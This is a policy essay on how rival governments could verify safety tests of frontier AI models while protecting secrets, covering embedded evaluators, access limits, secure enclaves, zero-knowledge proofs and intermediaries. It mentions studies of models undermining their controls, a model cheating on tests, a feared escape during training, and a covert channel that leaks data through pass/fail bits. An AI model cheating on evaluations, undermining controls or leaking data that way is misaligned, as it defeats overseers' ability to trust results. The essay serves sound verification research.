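Testers can also learn from a developer's safety argument without touching the model. When METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risks of automating AI research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Querying the model would not have revealed this problem. But sharing documents can also expose sensitive information, such as details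 about computing power and training, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester can't ask the model about. A rival worried about a model escaping during training would learn little from a visit in the last month before release.

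Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had access but little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit initially got two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

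### Embedded evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the company, the deepest access anyone has offered so far. With access comparable to an employee's, they could observe training, speak to staff, and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

Anthropic went first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and internal tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish without approval, subject to limited redactions.

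Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models even from METR's team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic wants METR to understand its models almost as well as its own staff do, so it has judged that METR can usually manage without the architecture.

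OpenAI's version, announced in November, is narrower. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person Apollo team that will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. A visiting team with only query access could work on just the second question. If it could also see the models' raw reasoning, it could make some progress on the fourth. Answering the other two would require records from inside the company.

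Critics say the terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

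There is no agreed standard for how much access outside evaluators should get. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers expects them to give evaluators appropriate access but doesn't specify what that is. The industry's guidance, from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them. Governments have begun to write their own guidance, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States. China is not a member, so a Chinese team would have no agreed list of what it could expect to see.

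It is too early to say what embedding will find, and six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team that size would spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents.

### Which access is worth its cost

One way to value deeper access is to estimate how many more dangerous models testers would catch with it. In the earlier example of officials with a 30% suspicion, cutting the miss rate from 50% to 20% lowered their remaining suspicion after a pass from about 18% to about 8%. But nobody knows the real miss rates. Redwood Research argues that neither current capability tests nor auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, strongly support claims that testers would have caught a problem.

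The 2025 and 2026 cases give a rough ranking of the kinds of access. Three kinds add a great deal of evidence and leak little: transcripts that testers can read but not keep, a developer's answers to specific questions, and a handful of output probabilities. Without the transcripts, a score may reflect cheating. Letting testers keep the raw reasoning, rather than only read it on site, adds hardly any evidence and makes copying the model much easier.

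Whether to switch off safeguards is a harder decision. Testing cyberattack skills without them gives the best evidence of what someone who stole the model could do, but it also gives the testers working attacks. Fine-tuning has the same benefit and risk, and it also requires the host to train the model on examples chosen by a rival.

Giving testers a copy of the weights is the clearest case of a large leak for almost no evidence. Casper and colleagues' list of the testing methods each level of access allows shows that testers who can run any analysis on the developer's machines, but can't copy the weights, can use every method open to testers who hold them. Sharing full lists of logits is nearly as bad a trade, since their main extra use is to check that the host hasn't swapped the model.

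Running a rival's analyses on the host's machines isn't automatically safe. Casper and colleagues warn that some innocent-looking results, such as the products of weights and activations, may be enough to reconstruct the weights. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests, and think contracts and professional rules could make auditors no riskier than employees. Companies seem to worry even about domestic evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

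Neither rule would do much about a tester from Beijing, who works for the rival and will go back to that job. An American court would also find it hard to punish such a tester for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Whatever the host shows a rival's experts in the deeper tests, it has to control what they take out of the room, because it can't rely on controlling them afterwards.

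## Whether technical barriers can release a verdict and hold back the rest

A host can use the test equipment to limit what testers take home, instead of relying on their promises. Some limits are simple settings on the testers' account. More ambitious designs use special chips or cryptography to compute a result from a model that the testers never see. Google first tried one of these designs on a commercial model in 2026, with friendly testers.

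### Restricted interfaces

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep a powerful model on their own machines and let outsiders use it only through controlled interactions. The developer can then restrict dangerous uses, as long as users can't modify the model or work out its design. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager favoured giving researchers the minimum access each project needs, and found that this minimum varied greatly between projects. A host and a rival would also have to choose restrictions to suit each test.

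| Restriction | What it protects | What evidence it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on questions and tokens | The model's abilities, because a copier gets too few examples | Rare failures (200 clean trials only put a bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate) |
| Hidden logits | The model's width, and hints about its hidden instructions | Dangerous answers that the model nearly gave, and a check for swapped models |
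| Summarised reasoning | The material that copiers value most | Signs that the model cheated or recognised the test |
| Supervised terminal on the host's premises | Anything the testers might photograph or record | The testers' own tools, and the secrecy of their questions |
| No export of transcripts | Examples for training a copy at home | A second opinion from colleagues at home |

A cap has to count tokens as well as questions, because one long task can yield more training material than a hundred short ones. It also has to cover all visits together. Five visits of 200 questions each would give someone copying the model 1,000 examples, as many as the 2025 experiment used to sharply improve Alibaba's open model.

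The host's software writes the summaries, so a host with something to hide could leave out evidence of cheating. The testers could guard against this by picking some transcripts at random after the test and reading the originals on the host's premises. If the summaries of 30 out of 200 transcripts left out something important, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of those 30 more than 96% of the time.

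Supervision stops visitors from copying material in bulk, and 200 solutions to programming problems are too much to memorise, but a visitor could still remember a one-sentence trick for getting past the safeguards.

The Open Skies Treaty limited how much detail visitors could see. According to Bucknall and colleagues, members had to agree beforehand on the resolution of the sensors on observation aircraft. The equivalent in a model test is to release only as much detail about the result as is needed to answer the agreed question.

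### Altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) describes a method they could use. Before the model picks each token, the method uses a stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which tokens would most harm a model trained on them, and makes those tokens more likely. The developer can choose how far the altered probabilities depart from the original ones.

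Altering the answers also makes them worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the method cut the copier's accuracy by about 40% and the answering model's own by about 20%. The protection may not last either, because copiers can overcome such defences with further training, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

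A host that altered its model's answers during a safety test would make the model look weaker. Suppose the two sides agreed to treat a model as dangerous if it completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model can complete 70%. If the alteration reduced its successes by a fifth, it would score 56% and pass as safe, even though the host had reported the score accurately. Testers who learned of the alteration would have to throw the result away. Testers who only suspected it couldn't tell whether the model was weak or its answers had been altered. Because American agencies recommend the practice, a Chinese team has a reason to doubt any low score, even without evidence that the host had used it.

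Telling the testers about the alteration wouldn't help much, because they would have to trust the host about how much the answers had been changed. The host could instead grade the original answers in front of the testers and alter only the copies that leave the building. But altered copies would be little use for checking the result, so it would be simpler to let no copies leave.

### An information budget

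The host can also limit the total information that comes out of a test, whatever form it takes. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a test has 200 tasks and the testers learn only whether the model passed each one, they learn at most 200 bits. If the model passes 10% of the tasks, they learn about 94 bits, because most results are failures they could have guessed.

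The 200 transcripts contain far more information than the 200 pass-or-fail verdicts, which take one bit each. If the transcripts average 2,000 tokens, they total 400,000 tokens, which at up to 17 bits a token could be as much as 6.8 million bits. Ordinary text is predictable and carries much less, but even a tenth of that figure is 3,400 times as much as the verdicts. The host could reveal even less than the verdicts by releasing only the number of passes, which takes less than 8 bits because there are 201 possible totals. Releasing only whether the total was above an agreed threshold takes one bit.

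Two hundred bits are too few to train a useful copy of the model or to recover a meaningful part of its weights. But a rival that chooses the questions can still use those bits to extract valuable information. Suppose the testers give the model a million-line program that Chinese intelligence knows American power stations use, and ask for the number of a line that contains a security flaw. They write the marking program so that the model "passes" if the first binary digit of its answer is 1. On the next task, they ask the same question and mark the second digit, and so on. Twenty verdicts are enough to identify one line in a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the model gives the same answer each time, 200 innocent-looking verdicts could reveal the locations of ten flaws.

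The host could prevent this by checking the tasks and the marking program, but it would then see the testers' questions, which they may want to keep secret. Releasing only the total score avoids that conflict, since the testers can't tell which tasks the model passed. But they could still collect totals over several visits using different questions, so the host would need to limit how much it discloses across all visits as well as in each test.

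Releasing less also removes evidence of mistakes, such as the records that exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. The two sides could have an agreed open-weight model count the transcripts that look like cheating, which would release only a few more bits. They would have to trust that model to detect cheating by a stronger one.

Some information can leak without being part of the result. If the testers know when the test started and finished, they can estimate how fast the model runs, which is a clue to its size. The host could prevent this by releasing every result at a fixed time.

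### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades ago. The best way to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead is to measure the radiation it emits, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Engineers therefore built information barriers, which take the full measurement inside a closed system and show the inspector only the answer to an agreed question.

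The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The agency's inspectors were to confirm that containers held plutonium from weapons without learning its exact composition. The equipment would check that plutonium was present, that its mixture of isotopes was typical of weapons, and that its mass exceeded an agreed minimum, then turn on a green or red light for each. Engineers built prototypes and lawyers drafted an agreement, but the three parties never used the system.

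Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007. In an exercise in 2009, Norway played the country dismantling a warhead and Britain played the inspectors, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of the plutonium. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries could practise without putting real secrets at risk. They also designed an information barrier.

Joint design mattered because neither side in an inspection can trust a device that the other has built. The host would worry that the inspectors' device secretly stored the whole measurement. The inspectors would worry that the host's device turned green for anything, or whenever someone pressed a hidden switch. They couldn't check by taking the device apart after it had measured a warhead, because it might still contain the warhead's secrets.

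One solution is to build several identical copies of the inspection device and let the inspectors choose at random which to use. If there are ten, the inspectors use one on the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged a single copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 90% chance that they will take it home and may find the trick. If the host has rigged all ten, every copy they take home will be rigged. This works only if the inspectors can recognise a rigged part, which is hard with modern microchips.

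### A measurement that never records the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to keep the secret out of the device entirely, adapting the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography.

The inspector would fire neutrons through an item and count how many came out at many points on the other side. Those counts would reveal a warhead's structure, so the host preloads each detector with a secret number of counts, chosen so that a real warhead should produce the same total at every detector. With invented numbers, suppose a real warhead would let 3,000 neutrons through to one detector and 4,200 to another. The host preloads the first with 2,000 counts and the second with 800, so after the test both show about 5,000, the total the inspector knew to expect. If someone had replaced part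 of the warhead with a lighter material that let 3,400 neutrons through to the first detector, it would show about 5,400. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically around 70, so the difference would stand out.

The host could try to cheat by choosing preloads that suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector tests both the item in question and a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and decides at random which set of preloaded detectors to use on each. Preloads that hid a fake would give the wrong total if used on the genuine warhead. The method therefore needs a genuine warhead for comparison, which the inspector might get by picking one at random from a missile on duty. In 2016, a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed in a laboratory that the idea worked, using metal cubes in place of warheads.

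AI models are much easier to compare than warheads, because software can compute a hash of the weights. This short fingerprint changes completely if anyone alters the file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Two models with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. But a hash can't show whether a model is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors already know what a warhead is and only have to confirm that they are looking at one, whereas AI testers have to run the model to find out what it can do.

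### Testing in a secure enclave

Secure enclaves are the closest thing to an information barrier for AI. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that even the machine's operator can't read. It also has a private key that depends on secrets built in at the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip produces an attestation by signing a hash of the software running inside it.

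Before a test, each side compares that hash with one it computed from software it has inspected. If they match, the host sends the encrypted weights and the testers send their encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used public stand-ins for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of waiting for the machines. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which the team said would have to change in a realistic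 test.

In August 2026, Google announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

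Google and its partners mainly wanted to keep test questions out of a model's training data, where they would make its later scores meaningless. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that this protection will matter most for highly sensitive tests, such as cyber tests or tests run by governments. It would suit a Chinese team that didn't want to reveal which railway signals it was worried about.

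The pilot did less to protect the host. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so they received the full text. A rival could train a model on such answers, and the host would have no record it could use to work out what the rival had learned. To keep the transcripts from the testers, the enclave would also have to grade the answers and release only the score. The openly published part of the software could then limit the length of the result, which would let the host enforce an information budget without seeing the questions.

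Each side may also have code that it doesn't want the other to read. The pilot's designers propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition proved too difficult, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. Google, which owned the model, also ran the cloud service, and it both signed and verified the enclave's attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google, and plan to improve it. AVERI was willing to accept it for a pilot, but a Chinese ministry probably wouldn't accept it for a real test.

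Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. A host could therefore stop a test that was going badly, though the testers would know it had done so.

### What enclaves cost and how large a model they can hold

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that releases only one aggregate result. The enclave publishes the result in a public log, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. The team tested the system on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three public tests.

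Their enclave ran on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics chip without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents, about 48 times as much. At that speed, the 400,000 tokens in the earlier example would take two and a half days. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one on the graphics chip. A rival would want to know that compression hadn't made the tested model look weaker.

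Enclaves slow newer chips much less than older ones. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on all eight. Badly configured software could increase the slowdown to 30 or 40%. Training was 10 to 13% slower, which suggests that testers could also fine-tune a model inside an enclave without seeing its weights or showing the host their examples. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in the result, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

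They also didn't test a model spread over several machines, as the largest models have to be. OpenMined's team warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal proprietary information about a model. The choice of hardware can also give away a model's size. Flash Lite ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it probably has no more than about 80 billion parameters, assuming 8 bits for each.

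The 2026 pilot also used only prompts and answers. An agent test would need the simulated networks and the agent's tools inside the enclave as well, so both sides would have more code to review. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, not computing power, are already the main obstacle.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof would let a rival verify a test without trusting a chip. The host runs the model on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that a model with a given hash gave a particular answer to a particular question. The testers can check the proof without seeing the weights.

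South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated this on several small models. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, producing one proof took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. Each token a language model generates needs a separate proof, although the host can produce many of them in parallel after the test.

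They also noticed that publishing the proofs together with the answers would let someone train a copycat model. They suggested adding a proof that the answers were marked correctly, so that the host can reveal only the score. This is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions but much harder when the model writes a program, because the proof has to show what happened when the program ran. The proof in their system also reveals the general type of model, though not its weights.

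Proofs have become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system published in 2024, took 388 seconds to prove a complete run of Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has about seven billion parameters. The time still depends heavily on the system and the hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens on an ordinary processor took 104 to 526 seconds across different sizes of GPT-2.

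Proof systems are best compared by proving time per parameter per token. According to *Sable* (2026), zkLLM takes about 30 trillionths of a second, and a newer system, FlashProve, takes 0.56 trillionths. If a secret model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, proving the 400,000 tokens from 200 transcripts would take about two weeks on one chip with zkLLM and about six hours with FlashProve. Part of the improvement comes from a faster chip. Six hours is also probably optimistic for an agent's transcripts, because FlashProve's figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens and longer texts should take longer per token. But if these rates hold for large models, a host could feasibly prove a test of this size.

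Some of the fastest methods don't guarantee secrecy. Sable is about as fast as FlashProve, but it isn't yet zero-knowledge. The method in the study of lightweight proofs takes only milliseconds, but it shows the checker a small sample of the model's weights and activations. That might not matter to a customer who wants to know that a company is running the promised model, but a rival would see more of the weights with each check.

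A proof also doesn't hide the questions from the host, who has to run the model on them. It can't show that the host tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, either. If the testers want to adapt their prompts to the model's answers, they have to see those answers, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A host could test a safe model and then use a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave as well. The enclave would refuse to load any model whose hash differed from the audited model's, and would sign each answer so that users could confirm which model produced it.

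South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested model. A developer that could be challenged at any time can't swap the model without risking being caught, even if it rarely has to produce a proof. If it used a different model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it. A Chinese tester would need some way to make those challenges without being a customer.

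Both methods have trouble with updates. Retraining a model even slightly gives it a completely different hash, so the two governments would have to decide which changes require a new test. A model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, filters and tools. The hash would have to cover these as well as the weights, because giving an agent a new tool could make it much more dangerous without changing its weights.

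An attestation or proof can show which model produced an answer, but it can't show that the host has no other models. A government could submit a domestic company's commercial model for testing and keep a more dangerous one on a military network. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty, because confirming that a hundred containers hold warheads doesn't show that no other warheads are hidden elsewhere.

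### Who makes the chips and who holds the machine

Enclave security assumes that the chip's manufacturer and the company operating the machine won't work together against the enclave's users. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital storing patient records but weaker for China, because the main suppliers of the enclaves in these experiments (Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon) are all American and might have to cooperate with Washington. If an American company hosted the test, Chinese testers would have to worry that the manufacturer could help the host forge an attestation. If American testers examined a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, the Chinese developer would have to worry about a hidden way to copy its weights. Chinese regulators raised similar concerns in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

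Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test in enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes the results more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose the United States and China each supplied one enclave, and each enclave had an independent 10% chance of an exploitable flaw. There would be a 1% chance that both enclaves were flawed and both results could be false. But a flaw in either enclave could expose the model, and the chance of at least one flaw would be 19%. An American developer would probably refuse to load its secret weights into a Chinese-made chip anyway.

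Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to break its protection. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could make a fake enclave appear genuine. Manufacturers generally don't promise that their enclaves will prevent physical attacks of this sort.

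The danger therefore depends on who has the machine. If it is in the host's building, the host might forge a result or read the testers' questions, but the host's weights would be fairly safe. A rival that had the machine in its own building could try to steal them. The two sides could buy ten identical machines on the open market, pick one at random and dismantle the rest, as with the warhead detectors. This would make it harder for either government to rig a particular machine, but it wouldn't protect against a flaw the manufacturer had put in every chip. The two sides would also have to keep the chosen machine somewhere neither could open it unobserved.

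## Whether a neutral intermediary can keep secrets and be believed

If two governments want to keep a test machine where neither can open it unobserved, they need a third party to look after it. They could also ask this neutral intermediary to run the test and report only the agreed findings.

Supporters can argue that only a neutral intermediary combines deep access with revealing little to the rival state. An intermediary could switch off the safeguards, read the raw reasoning and question the developer's engineers, much as METR's team can inside Anthropic. Its testers could also follow up on an odd answer, whereas an enclave runs a program that the two sides fixed in advance. Chinese officials might receive one page about an American model and no transcripts.

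The intermediary must not pass on secrets, deliberately or accidentally, and both governments must accept its result even when they dislike it. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. Beijing would believe a team more readily if some of its members were Chinese, but Washington would then trust the team less with the model.

Doubts about an intermediary's neutrality make its results less convincing. In the earlier example, Chinese officials see a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and a pass from their own experts lowers it to about 8%. Suppose they think there is a one-in-four chance that the intermediary is under American influence. An independent intermediary would miss one dangerous model in five, as their own experts would, while one under American influence would miss nine in ten, as the developer would. Overall, the officials would expect the intermediary to miss 37.5%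 of dangerous models, so a pass would lower their estimate only to about 14%.

The risk of a leak grows with the size of the team. If each member had an independent 2% chance (another invented figure) of passing something to a foreign intelligence service in a given year, a team of ten would have an 18% chance of at least one leak that year, and a team of forty would have a 55% chance.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

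The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War. Its job was to make sure Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It had little money and few staff of its own, so governments lent it inspectors and kept paying their salaries. From 1993 its second-in-command was an American, Charles Duelfer.

Iraq hid documents and equipment, so UNSCOM's inspectors began intercepting radio traffic from the Iraqi units they suspected of moving them. The inspectors could record the signals but couldn't decode them, so they asked friendly governments, including those of the United States and Israel, for help. In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping and, according to the inspector Scott Ritter, kept the results largely to itself.

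American intelligence also used UNSCOM's camera system for its own spying. UNSCOM watched some Iraqi factories by remote camera and sent the pictures back through a chain of radio relays. American technicians who worked on the system hid equipment in it that picked up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's leaders said they had not known about it.

Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, resigned in protest in August 1998. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, and on 8 January US officials admitted it. The story of the equipment in the camera system came out in March.

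UNSCOM had already pulled its inspectors out in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them back. The strikes hit Saddam's security services as well as suspected weapons sites, so Iraqi officials could argue that the inspectors had helped choose targets. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue rather than staff borrowed from governments. They did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

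The new rules dealt with the first condition but not the second. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles but still had unanswered questions, and the United States invaded in March 2003 without accepting that the stockpiles might not exist. Duelfer, who later led the American search for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks after the 1991 war.

Both states would have agreed to an AI intermediary, whereas UNSCOM was imposed on Iraq after it lost a war. But the intermediary could easily become as dependent on outside help as UNSCOM was. Many of the people who know how to get the most out of the leading models work for American companies, or for institutes that work closely with them. If the intermediary borrowed staff, tools or computers from them, American intelligence would have the same opening it had with UNSCOM, and Beijing would distrust the intermediary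 because of that history.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a much longer record. To check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, its inspectors enter commercial plants full of trade secrets.

The agency's safeguards rules, as published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), require it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Staff may share a secret only with the director general and with colleagues the director general has authorised because they need it for their work. Under the agency's standard agreement, a state can also object to particular inspectors, and can keep its most sensitive design documents in the country and have inspectors read them there. American companies can ask their own regulator, the NRC, not to send such documents to the agency.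 The NRC says its policy is to balance a company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate.

An AI developer could use all of these rules. It could refuse a particular tester or show its architecture on a screen in its own office.

The agency is much worse at keeping its reports secret. On 13 November 2026 it sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, and a news agency had seen it the same day (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Two days later Iran's foreign ministry complained that such leaks happen repeatedly and blamed American and European pressure, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In 2020 an Iranian envoy had already complained that a report based on a confidential letter from Iran reached the media before the agency's governing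 board could examine it (IRNA, *La AIEA debe responsabilizarse de proteger la información confidencial sobre salvaguardas*).

Anyone with a copy could be the leaker, including officials of the member states, so the leaks may not have come from inspectors. But they show that a finding is hard to protect once many governments have it. An AI intermediary could send its findings to only two governments, and each would know that any leak had come from itself, the other government or the intermediary.

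Iran has made more serious accusations with less evidence. In September 2026 it said that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had helped saboteurs attack Iranian nuclear sites, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). Iranian media had earlier published documents that they said showed the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, cooperating with Israel. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence in them, though JNS is itself partisan.

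In March 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna accused IAEA chief Rafael Grossi of revealing the location of nuclear materials and facilities, which it called a breach of the safeguards agreement (Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams Grossi’s remarks as violation of safeguards deal*). The day before, he had told a Washington audience that a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was underground and that inspectors had not visited it (Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*). In November the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, so he can't have revealed much about that plant.

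Even unproven accusations do harm. Iran has kept inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the agency can't verify a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that its guidelines say it should check every month. Iran's main stated reason is the threat of further attacks, but Iran also cited confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. An inspector would be an obvious person to take that money, and an AI tester who knew how a leading model worked could probably ask for more.

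Secrecy also makes the agency harder to believe. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, complained that the agency's annual report no longer showed whether inspectors had met their targets at each site and in each state. Readers could see the agency's conclusion but could not check it. A rival would have to take even more on trust from an AI intermediary that reported only "pass", since the IAEA at least measures definite quantities, such as kilograms of uranium.

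### The Huawei centre in Britain

Of these cases, Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, comes closest to testing a rival's software. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security risks in Huawei equipment used by British phone and internet companies. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, while the British state controlled most other aspects of how it was run.

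The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021) describes how the centre was run. Its 39 staff examined Huawei's source code inside a secure building. They needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers, and its cyber security arm chose which products the centre analysed. From 2014 the head of that arm chaired a board that oversaw the centre, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Government-funded auditors checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

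Board members and other outsiders who received information could not disclose it without its owner's written consent, unless a court or the law required them to. In its reports, the board describes no leak of Huawei's code and does not address whether GCHQ could attack Huawei's customers in other countries through a flaw that the centre found. Beijing would want to know this about any similar centre for AI.

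The centre was good at finding faults. It produced 30 reports in 2020, and Huawei repaired every vulnerability the centre reported that year. The centre was much less able to say that the equipment was safe. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board judged that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18 the board could give "only limited assurance", because the centre's own work had exposed new problems. The board repeated that verdict in its *Annual Report 2020* (2020), blaming serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering, but judged the centre itself competent and independent.

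The experts had access to the source code for ten years and ended up less reassured than they had been midway through. This doesn't mean the test failed, because their early confidence was probably misplaced and further inspection corrected it. But a state that admits an intermediary in the hope of a clean report should expect a similar result.

The centre also struggled to show that the code it read was the code in use. Programmers write source code, and software turns it into the binary files that run on the equipment. Unless the two match, a clean review is weak evidence about the real network. By the end of 2020, Huawei had provided products that met the British standard for this in eight cases, and had promised to do the same for everything it later sold to British carriers. Hashes make the equivalent check much easier for an AI model.

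Huawei could slow the centre's work by delivering hardware late, without refusing any request. In 2020, hardware arrived late for six of the centre's nine requests, and auditors had reported similar delays in earlier years. The board decided that the delays had not harmed the centre's work.

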